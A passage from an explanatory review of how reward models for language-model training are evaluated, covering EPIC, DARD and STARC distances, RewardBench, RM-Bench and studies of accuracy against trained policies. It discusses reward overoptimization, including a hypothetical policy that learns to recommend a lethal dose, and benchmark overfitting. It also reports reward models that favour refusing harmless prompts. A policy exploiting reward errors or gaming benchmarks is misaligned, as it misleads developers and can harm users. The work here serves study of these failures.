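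| Move | True | Shaped | Flawed | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | Flawed, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Hall to goal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Goal to hall | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Without the first step, the shaped reward would be at a distance of 0.45 from the true reward and the flawed reward at 0.46, so the harmless change would look about as bad as the harmful one. With the first step, the distances are 0 for the shaped reward and 0.53 for the flawed one.

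Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures coverage: no transition may be more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as in the coverage distribution. In the example, K is 4 and the bound for the flawed reward is over 40. An agent starting in the hall actually loses 0.67, and no policy could lose more than 2. The bound is therefore useless as an estimate here, but it does guarantee that regret falls to zero as the distance does, provided that K stays fixed.

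EPIC distances predicted policy returns better than the bound suggests. In a simulated maze, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2. Two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 led to returns of −5.5 and −5.6, and two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to −27.3 and −30.7. The two rewards with small distances also led to much better returns in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

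### DARD and STARC

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward for moves that can't happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such moves, and its values for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose next states that are at least roughly possible.

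In a task where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, one learned reward produced policies at least as good as the true reward did. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, close to that of an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In a robot arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression, although policies trained on them earned returns of 33 and 82, respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely reflected how much worse the first policy would be. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward.

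In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) objected to EPIC's regret bound because it compares regret with the overall size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. They instead divided regret by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way.

STARC, or standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances with three steps: canonicalize, divide by the size of the result, and measure how far apart the two rewards are. Its canonicalization also removes a second harmless change. If an action leads to either of two states half the time, paying 2 for one state and nothing for the other is worth the same as paying 1 for both. For any STARC distance d, there are positive constants L and U such that

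L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d

The worst case covers every pair of policies in which the learned reward rates the second at least as high as the first. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The constants in the regret bounds depend on the environment. As Gleave and colleagues had pointed out, no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

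Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, a moderate gain. The results also depended on how size and distance were measured. One alternative reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalization to 0.052. In a continuous robot arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The four rewards they tested were in the expected order, but the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when the correct value was 0.

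### A rare mistake that ruins the optimum

All these guarantees depend on coverage. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a safe dose of a drug. Nearly all the chatbot's answers have gold rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model matches those rewards exactly. But one answer in 10,000 recommends a lethal dose, and the reward model gives it +10 when its gold reward is −10.

If researchers draw test pairs from the policy's own answers, about one pair in 5,000 contains the lethal answer, so pairwise accuracy is 99.98%. The average error in the score is 0.002. A test with 3,000 pairs would miss the mistake about 55% of the time. Yet the policy that maximizes the reward model's score always recommends the lethal dose, which is the worst possible result.

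With best-of-N, the harm depends on how hard the developer optimizes:

| N | Chance that the lethal answer is among the N | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −5.95 |

This is an overoptimization curve, produced by a single error.

If a reward model is wrong only about answers with a total probability of p, its accuracy on pairs from the same source is at least 1 − 2p. But if its top-scoring answer is one of those answers, the regret can be as large as the rewards allow, however small p is. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lukas Fluri and others that makes this point, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

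Regret is bounded if every possible answer has a probability of at least q in the test data. An average error of e then means that no score is off by more than e/q, so regret can't exceed 2e/q. If q is one in 10,000, guaranteeing regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005, which is one-fortieth of the error in the example. Most of the answers a language model could write are far less probable than one in 10,000.

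Gleave and colleagues designed a reward to mislead EPIC in a similar way. Their "Mirage" reward matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. Its EPIC distance was 0.017 when they sampled the maze with random moves and 0.00005 with an expert's moves, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4. When they mixed random and expert moves, the samples reached the remote spot and the distance rose to 0.40. The regret bound still held in the first two cases, but K was very large.

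Such errors may do less damage in practice than at the optimum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect a policy gradient run of limited length, because the policy rarely produces those answers. But the answers must be exponentially less probable as training gets longer.

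### What a KL penalty repairs

A KL penalty also limits how much a policy can exploit a rare error. The formula behind DPO gives the best policy under a penalty of strength λ. In the drug example with λ = 5, that policy gives the lethal answer 0.07% of the time, and the average gold reward is 0.51, up from 0.50. With λ = 2, the lethal answer's share rises to 1.1% and the average falls to 0.42. With λ = 1, the share is 56% and the average is −5.4. No value of λ raises the average above about 0.51, although the best answers are worth 1, so a penalty strong enough to keep the lethal answer rare also prevents nearly all the improvement.

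A policy that always gives the lethal answer has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, from its starting model. OpenAI's final summarization policies had a larger divergence from theirs.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the KL penalty is enough. They wrote the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the error is independent of the gold reward, both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare very quickly), and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but are no better than it.

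A policy can raise its average score by 1 by writing an answer with a score of t about once in every t attempts. If the original policy gave answers that good with probability 1/t², the new policy's KL divergence from the original is about 0.04 for t = 100 and 0.001 for t = 10,000. With a light tail, where that probability was e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1.

Kwa and colleagues found that the score distributions of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings that would get extreme scores from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that used the best such string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results reduce the concern about heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of quality. The drug example fails for that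 reason, because its error falls on the worst answer even though its scores are bounded.

### Why RLHF kept accuracy

EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure the distance to a known reward, which nobody has in RLHF. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers usually learn a reward because they don't know the true one. Shang and colleagues give the lack of a known reward as a main reason for the adoption of accuracy, which doesn't require one.

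Gleave and colleagues had suggested getting around this by training a strong reward model on a large human dataset and using it as the reference. If its distance from the true reward is at most ε, the error in any distance measured from it is also at most ε, but nobody can measure ε without the true reward.

The distances also suit a different kind of problem, such as a robot that earns rewards over many steps in an environment researchers can simulate. A reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so there are no intermediate rewards to canonicalize. For a single choice, as Skalse and colleagues explain, two scoring rules are equivalent when they differ only by a constant and a positive scale. For one prompt, EPIC therefore reduces to the correlation between two sets of scores. This correlation can still be more informative than accuracy because it takes the size of the error into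 account. In the drug example, the distance over all the policy's answers is 0.33 despite the 99.98% accuracy, but a sample without the lethal answer gives a distance of 0.

Coverage is also much harder to achieve for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. If the test distribution covered them evenly, K could be that large, and the regret bound would be too loose to be useful. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC performs poorly even in ordinary reinforcement learning environments when researchers have sampled few of the possible transitions.

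A few researchers have applied parts of this work to newer models. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes EPIC distances for rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but in tasks where a known goal supplies the true reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, came closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained a small language model through four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. Citing STARC, they rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measured the difference between the two score distributions. The difference grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point, most rapidly in the first round. But this method doesn't check whether the proxy and gold rewards give high scores to the same answers.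 If the scores were spread symmetrically around their mean, a proxy that ranked every answer in reverse could have the same score distribution as the gold reward.

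## RewardBench and the reward model leaderboards, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, anyone could download dozens of reward models, but developers had no common test to compare them. Distance measures such as EPIC required a true reward, and many newer preference datasets came without test sets. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench* on March 20, 2024. Ai2 ranked more than 30 reward models by pairwise accuracy on a public leaderboard and invited developers to submit others. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues described RewardBench as the standard benchmark for assessing reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

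### The test and its scoring

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the pairs fall into four sections. The last column gives the results of ArmoRM, the leader when Lambert and colleagues updated their paper in June 2024:

| Section | Pairs | Typical pair | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from a strong chatbot and one from a much weaker chatbot | 96.9% |
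| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the prompt and a polished answer to a slightly different prompt | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and the same code with a bug | 97.3% |

RewardBench's overall score is an average of section scores, so each pair in a small section counts for more. The Reasoning section also gives mathematics and programming equal weight, although it has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 programming pairs. As a result, one Chat pair affects the average of the four sections about 5.5 times as much as one programming pair.

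A fifth section contained about 17,000 pairs from older test sets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight because the labels were noisy and the tasks poorly defined. ArmoRM got 74.3% on it, so its overall score was

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Nearly every model scored lower on the older sets, so some developers gave their models an advantage by not reporting results on them. In the leaderboard discussion *Separate Scores*, Haoxiang-Wang pointed out that a 70-billion-parameter model that averaged 89.0 on the four main sections ranked above ArmoRM, which averaged 90.8 on them. Nathan Lambert, who led the project, then left the older sets out of the default ranking. Later scores are therefore comparable with ArmoRM's 90.8.

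### What a right answer changes

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a factual error or a bug in the other. They assembled most of the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. They argued that a good reward model should be right on every such pair. This avoids the problem with older test sets, where labelers' mistakes limit the accuracy a model can reach.

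RewardBench also changes what accuracy means. In the summarization project, accuracy estimated how often a reward model would agree with a labeler about summaries the policy might write. RewardBench is more like an exam, and a high score doesn't show how often a model agrees with people when neither answer contains a clear mistake. Tülu 2 70B, a chatbot trained with DPO, scored 97.5% on Chat but only 52.8% on the older preference data, where guessing would score about 50%.

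In the Safety section, the right answer also depends on what the researchers think a chatbot should refuse. The section includes harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, for which the helpful answer counts as correct. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal in 18% of pairs with dangerous requests and the helpful answer in 94.8% of pairs with these harmless prompts. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal in 93.0% of the dangerous pairs but the helpful answer in only 41.6% of the harmless ones. Readers can't tell from the models' overall Safety scores, 54.3% and 76.3%, which mistake each one makes.

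A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a language model's failed attempt, so a reward model could gain points by favoring the style of reference solutions. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain such clues. They tried to keep chosen answers no longer than rejected ones, but in the easiest Chat subset the chosen answers average about 2,280 characters and the rejected ones about 650, so always picking the longer answer would probably score well there.

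### Why accuracy suited a leaderboard

Developers build reward models in several ways, and their outputs are hard to compare. A classifier gives each answer a number on its own scale. A DPO model gives a log ratio of two probabilities. A prompted judge, which is an ordinary chatbot asked to compare two answers, may only name the winner. Pairwise accuracy can be measured for all of them because they can all pick a winner. Measures that use the size of the gap between two answers' scores would have required putting the scores on a common scale.

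Lambert and colleagues also looked at how the scores were distributed. Few of the classifiers had bell-shaped score distributions, and fewer still had distributions centered on zero. They left the question of which distribution works best for reinforcement learning to later researchers. They may have chosen accuracy because it makes different kinds of model comparable, but this is an inference, since they didn't give that reason.

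RewardBench ranked many models that nobody had designed as reward models. Three of the top five models on its first leaderboard were chatbots trained with DPO. Scoring such a model properly requires the model its DPO training started from. When Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models without their starting models, accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 percentage points. With a similar but wrong starting model, accuracy fell to about chance. Some developers hadn't identified the starting model, so their DPO models could score low because that information was missing.

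The researchers built RewardBench because the old test sets had low ceilings and new ones were lacking, and because they wanted to make a poorly understood part of RLHF easier to study. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), who copied the format in *FormalRewardBench*, say that RewardBench lets researchers compare reward models without training runs, and that they built their own benchmark because such runs are expensive. Evaluating one model on RewardBench took about 12 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip.

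Nobody had yet shown that a higher RewardBench score led to a better policy. Ai2 left this question to future work in its announcement. Lambert and colleagues called it "a crucial next step" and said they had begun experiments with best-of-N and PPO. Ai2 still encouraged researchers to use the leaderboard to "inform their experimental design decisions" when training language models.

### Higher scores and overlapping prompts

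The best scores rose quickly:

| Date | Leading reward model | Average of the four sections |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 |
| Before July 2025 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 |

The October 2024 leader came from Skywork AI, a Chinese company. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained it on about 80,000 public preference pairs, compared with 700,000 in a popular alternative dataset. They also used RewardBench to choose a loss function. The standard Bradley-Terry loss scored 93.8, ahead of 93.7 for a version with an adjustable temperature and 93.6 for one that put more weight on difficult pairs. Each Chat pair is worth about 0.07 points, so different results on two of them could reverse the order of the top two losses. The experiment is good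 evidence against the worst alternative, which scored 87.6, but the gaps between the best losses are too small to rank them.

The RewardBench team told Skywork that some of its training prompts also appeared in the benchmark. The main source was a dataset called Magpie Ultra, whose creators had given Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it generate the user's question. Some of the generated questions matched benchmark prompts almost word for word. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert wrote that he thought Meta had probably trained Llama on those prompts. Some of RewardBench's prompts had come from popular training sets.

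A search for shared runs of at least seven words matched 673 of the 2,985 benchmark prompts (23%), including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts and 297 of the 984 programming prompts. Skywork wasn't unusual, since the same search matched 800 benchmark prompts with the 700,000-pair dataset that developers had used to train several other leading models.

This overlap doesn't seem to have inflated Skywork's scores. When the researchers removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained, the larger model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one's from 92.5 to 93.1. Both models also improved on Reasoning, the section with most of the matches. The cleaned data still matched 460 benchmark prompts, but removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. The overlap was also in the prompts, so the training data didn't necessarily include the answers that the benchmark compares.

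Tuning on the benchmark may have been a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues had reached 96.8 by filtering their data further, with a model they didn't release. They wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a reward model that would work better in RLHF. A developer can overfit without copying any test prompts, by trying many datasets and losses and keeping whichever scores highest. Leaderboards reward this kind of search, but how much of the rise in scores came from it is unknown.

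### RM-Bench and the effect of style

In October 2024, Liu, Yao and colleagues argued in *RM-Bench* that many benchmark pairs were too easy. If a strong model wrote the better answer and a weak model wrote the worse one, a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. For most of their own pairs, they used GPT-4o to write both answers, which differ in small but important ways. They calculated accuracy with the same formula as RewardBench.

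One example concerns Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says quantum entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so it ranked this pair correctly by only 0.01. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66, incorrectly ranking it above the correct answer.

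RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Each correct version is compared with each wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The two answers have the same style in three of these, the correct answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three. Skywork's smaller model, which scored more than 92% on RewardBench, averaged 70.1% over all nine. Its accuracy fell to 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, below the 50% expected from guessing.

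These results are strong evidence against treating a high RewardBench score as proof that a reward model recognizes good answers. They also show that pairwise accuracy can reveal a specific weakness when researchers choose pairs that isolate it. Liu, Yao and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with policy performance after PPO, a correlation Ai2 had not yet shown for RewardBench.

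### Gains that did not carry over

Skywork's researchers later made a similar criticism of RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. The scores were positively correlated overall. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Their detailed results include these models, with the last column averaging six newer tests, one of which is RM-Bench:

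| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Six newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 68.6 |

Among the first five models, higher RewardBench scores go with higher averages. But the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 3 points higher than InternLM2's on RewardBench and 7 points lower on RM-Bench. The last model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scores almost 10 points below LDL-Reward on RewardBench but slightly above it on the newer tests.

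Sixteen of the 20 highest-ranked models on the leaderboard shared the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The Skywork researchers concluded that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024, even though scores had kept rising.

Skywork was also promoting new models that did well on the other tests. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) was suspicious of these results because a model with 8 billion parameters had beaten every rival on all seven benchmarks, with 97.8% on RewardBench and 96% on RM-Bench. Skywork had trained it on 40 million pairs and hadn't released them, so nobody outside could check whether they overlapped with the benchmarks.

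Wang also looked for overfitting to JudgeBench, another of the seven benchmarks. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters from the answers, which shouldn't affect which answer is correct. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The model trained on 40 million pairs lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, below a version trained on less data. The extra loss amounts to about a dozen questions, and Wang didn't claim to have proved contamination. But the test is reasonable and suggests that some of the model's advantage depended on the benchmark's format.

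Wang also argued that developers who publish their training data are at a disadvantage, because others can check it for overlap with the benchmark, while rivals who hide theirs get the same credit for a high score. Any benchmark with public answers has this problem, whatever measure it uses. Ai2 later released RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Lambert then told VentureBeat (*Your AI models are failing in production*) that the first version had worked as intended but "didn't fully capture the complexity of real-world human preferences".

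### The format in new fields

Other researchers reused the chosen-and-rejected format for new kinds of data. M-RewardBench covers 23 languages, VL-RewardBench covers questions about images, and VideoRewardBench covers video. By 2026 there were versions for specialized work.

FormalRewardBench has 250 pairs of mathematical proofs written for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. In each pair, one proof is valid and the other contains one of five kinds of error, such as a wrong assumption or misleading comments that justify a false step. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 70.1%, when models scored each proof separately. Its accuracy was 59.8% when models compared the two proofs directly and had to pick the valid one in both orders, where random guessing would get 25%.

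Ulusan and colleagues wanted reward models for proofs because Lean gives a proof that fails at the last step the same zero as one that is wrong throughout. But every pair in their benchmark contains a valid proof and an invalid attempt, and Lean can already check which is which. The benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can recognize the better of two failed proofs, which training would require. The format makes it easy to collect pairs whose labels are certain, but those pairs may not be the most useful ones.

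Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LegalRewardBench* from 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. They scored answers from about 30 models against a rubric, chose pairs with a clear difference in score, and kept those where a human annotator agreed which answer was better. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a prompted judge, had the highest accuracy, 86.9%. The best classifier, a Skywork model, got 78.1%, compared with 93.7% on RewardBench. In a repeat check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with one another about 79% of the time, counting ties. So even with a rubric, the choice between two legal answers is sometimes less certain than the choice between a correct program and one with a bug.

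Some newer benchmarks add a second measure. *PRMB* (2026), which tests reward models on counseling conversations, ranks them by averaging their pairwise accuracy with the rate at which they pick the best of several answers. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model gets 83.7% on pairs and 60.9% on picking the best answer. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model does slightly worse than a small Skywork model on pairs but slightly better at picking the best answer. *RMGAP* also checks whether a reward model keeps the same ranking when the prompt is reworded.

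Researchers sometimes turn these stricter tests back into pairs. RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the best of four answers, but *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each such item into three comparisons, and *EnGRICH* (2026) turns 1,763 items into 5,289 comparisons in the same way. This is convenient for judges that accept only two answers at a time. But if each comparison counts separately, a model that prefers one wrong answer to the right one can still get two-thirds of the credit for that item, while the original scoring gives it none.

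Ai2 has frozen the first leaderboard, but researchers still use its test pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, while *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) uses RewardBench 2 but not the original. Without a live leaderboard, researchers choose which models to compare theirs with. *RightDiff* claims to surpass all open-source reward models with 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Its comparison omits Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, which was built on the same base model and had scored 93.7% and 82.6%.

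## Tests of accuracy against trained policies, 2023 to 2024

RewardBench left open whether a higher score leads to a better policy. To find out, researchers have to train policies on several reward models and check whether the more accurate ones produce better policies. Five groups reported such tests in 2023 and 2024. One concluded that accuracy was the best predictor of policy quality it had tried, and another that moderately accurate reward models work best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups measured accuracy and trained policies, and from how few reward models they compared.

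### A reversed ranking and a near tie

Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in 2023, studied whether a language model could replace human labelers. In one experiment, the language model PaLM 2 labelled pairs of Reddit summaries using two different prompts. The short prompt simply asked which summary was better. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and told the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of labels, trained a policy on each reward model, and asked people to compare the two policies' summaries:

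| Labelling prompt | Labels matching human choices | Reward model accuracy | Head-to-head wins | Wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% | 45% |
| Detailed | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% | 55% |

People preferred the policy with the higher-quality labels, even though its reward model was almost four points less accurate.

The 59% result is statistically significant, so people did prefer that policy, but it comes from only one comparison, and a second pair of training runs might have come out differently. Results also varied between evaluations. Policies trained with the detailed prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time in one evaluation and 67% in another, while the policy trained with the short prompt beat it 63% of the time. The researchers also chose the final version of each policy partly by reading its answers, so the result didn't depend on the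 reward model alone.

The same paper makes a broader comparison between reward models trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels. Those trained on human labels were more accurate on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. Yet people liked the resulting policies about equally on the first two tasks. On the third, the policy trained with AI labels gave harmless replies 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. That would raise the test accuracy of the reward models trained on human labels without necessarily making them better for training policies.

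A team that included several of RewardBench's developers ran a test with four reward models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used two sizes of reward model and two sets of training data. One set was UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-labelled comparisons, and the other mixed UltraFeedback with five more datasets. They started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 that averaged 56.8 on a suite of 11 benchmarks:

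| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, average | PPO, mathematics | PPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

(The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks with long answers, so it isn't comparable with the last column.)

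All four reward models improved the policy by about five points. The one with the highest RewardBench score led to the lowest average after PPO, and the one with the lowest score led to the second-highest average. But the four averages span only 1.2 points, and the setup in the first row scored 61.7 instead of 62.2 when Ivison and colleagues used it again to test training speed. They also used a weaker KL penalty with the 70B models. So the table shows that a 19-point difference on RewardBench made no visible difference to the policy, but not that RewardBench ranks reward models backwards.

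A better reward model can also fail to help because of the prompts used in training. With best-of-16, the 70B model trained on mixed data raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 46.0% to 67.5%, the best result of the four. With PPO, it raised the share only to 51.5%. In best-of-16, the reward model chose among answers to the test problems, while in PPO it scored answers to general prompts, and the policy had to apply what it learned from them to the test problems. When the training prompts came from the mathematics benchmark's own training set instead, the best policy reached 62%.

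### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues wanted enough reward models to calculate a correlation, so they trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used about 112,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each reward model. Each reward model then served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

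For each pair, accuracy was the share of RewardBench's answer pairs that the proxy put in the same order as the gold model. The policy was the same Llama 3 model. The researchers optimized it against each reward model twice, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO, then measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold model − starting gold reward)

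If optimizing the gold model raises the gold reward from 1 to 5, and optimizing the proxy raises it to 4, the result is 0.75. This measure correlated with accuracy as follows:

| Measure of association | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (compares ranks) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson (compares values) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The values of tau, converted in the same way as for ranked web pages, mean that the more accurate of two proxies led to the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. The mean reciprocal rank measures how highly the policy ranks when a developer always picks the most accurate proxy. It is 1 if that proxy always gives the best policy and 0.5 if it always gives the second best. Picking one of nine proxies at random would average 0.31.

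Wen and colleagues call this a "weak positive correlation" and stress that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. They suggest that accuracy predicted best-of-N better because best-of-N changes the policy's answers less than PPO does.

The figures are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because all the pairs are drawn from the same ten reward models and their policies. The PPO figure is especially unstable. An appendix on KL penalties uses the same reward models, but its Spearman correlation with no penalty is 0.48 instead of 0.61. It rises to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, but the mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.52 to 0.40.

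Flipping labels may also be a favorable test for accuracy, because it mostly varies how much random error a reward model has learned from, and accuracy ought to be a good guide to random error. Public reward models differ in more systematic ways, such as how much they favor long answers. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the share of flipped labels, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well than when they varied the size and type of the underlying language model. They thought this might be because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were so similar. They also compared public reward models' RewardBench accuracy with GPT-4o's ratings of the answers selected by best-of-32. The two were again positively related, with a lot of scatter.

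Even among the models with flipped labels, those with similar accuracy could behave differently under heavy optimization. The gold reward hardly fell as N increased when the gold model had no flipped labels, but when 15% of its labels were flipped, the gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, which is more than random noise alone would explain.

### Which pairs to test on

Wen and colleagues also used this experiment to test whether changing the test set made accuracy a better predictor. Among test sets built from four language models' answers, the one using the policy's own answers had, by a small margin, the highest Spearman correlation for PPO (0.65), but it had the lowest for best-of-N (0.64).

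The quality of the test answers mattered more. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold score and drew the preferred and rejected answers from different parts of the list. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the preferred answer came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down, and for PPO when the preferred answer came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. PPO pushed the policy further toward high-scoring answers, so it became more important that the proxy could tell good answers from average ones, which is harder than what many of RewardBench's Chat pairs test.

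For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while the correlation for accuracy in any other category was at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics pairs was only 0.15, lower than that for safety pairs. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, because a single policy learns from all of them. As GPT-4o reworded a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation for PPO fell steadily, while the correlation for best-of-N was less affected.

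Their main practical suggestion is to test more answers per prompt. With five answers, there are ten pairs to compare, and researchers can use measures that look at the whole list:

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Pearson correlation of scores, five answers | 0.663 | 0.685 |
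| ξ, a newer rank correlation, five answers | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error, five answers | 0.173 | 0.063 |

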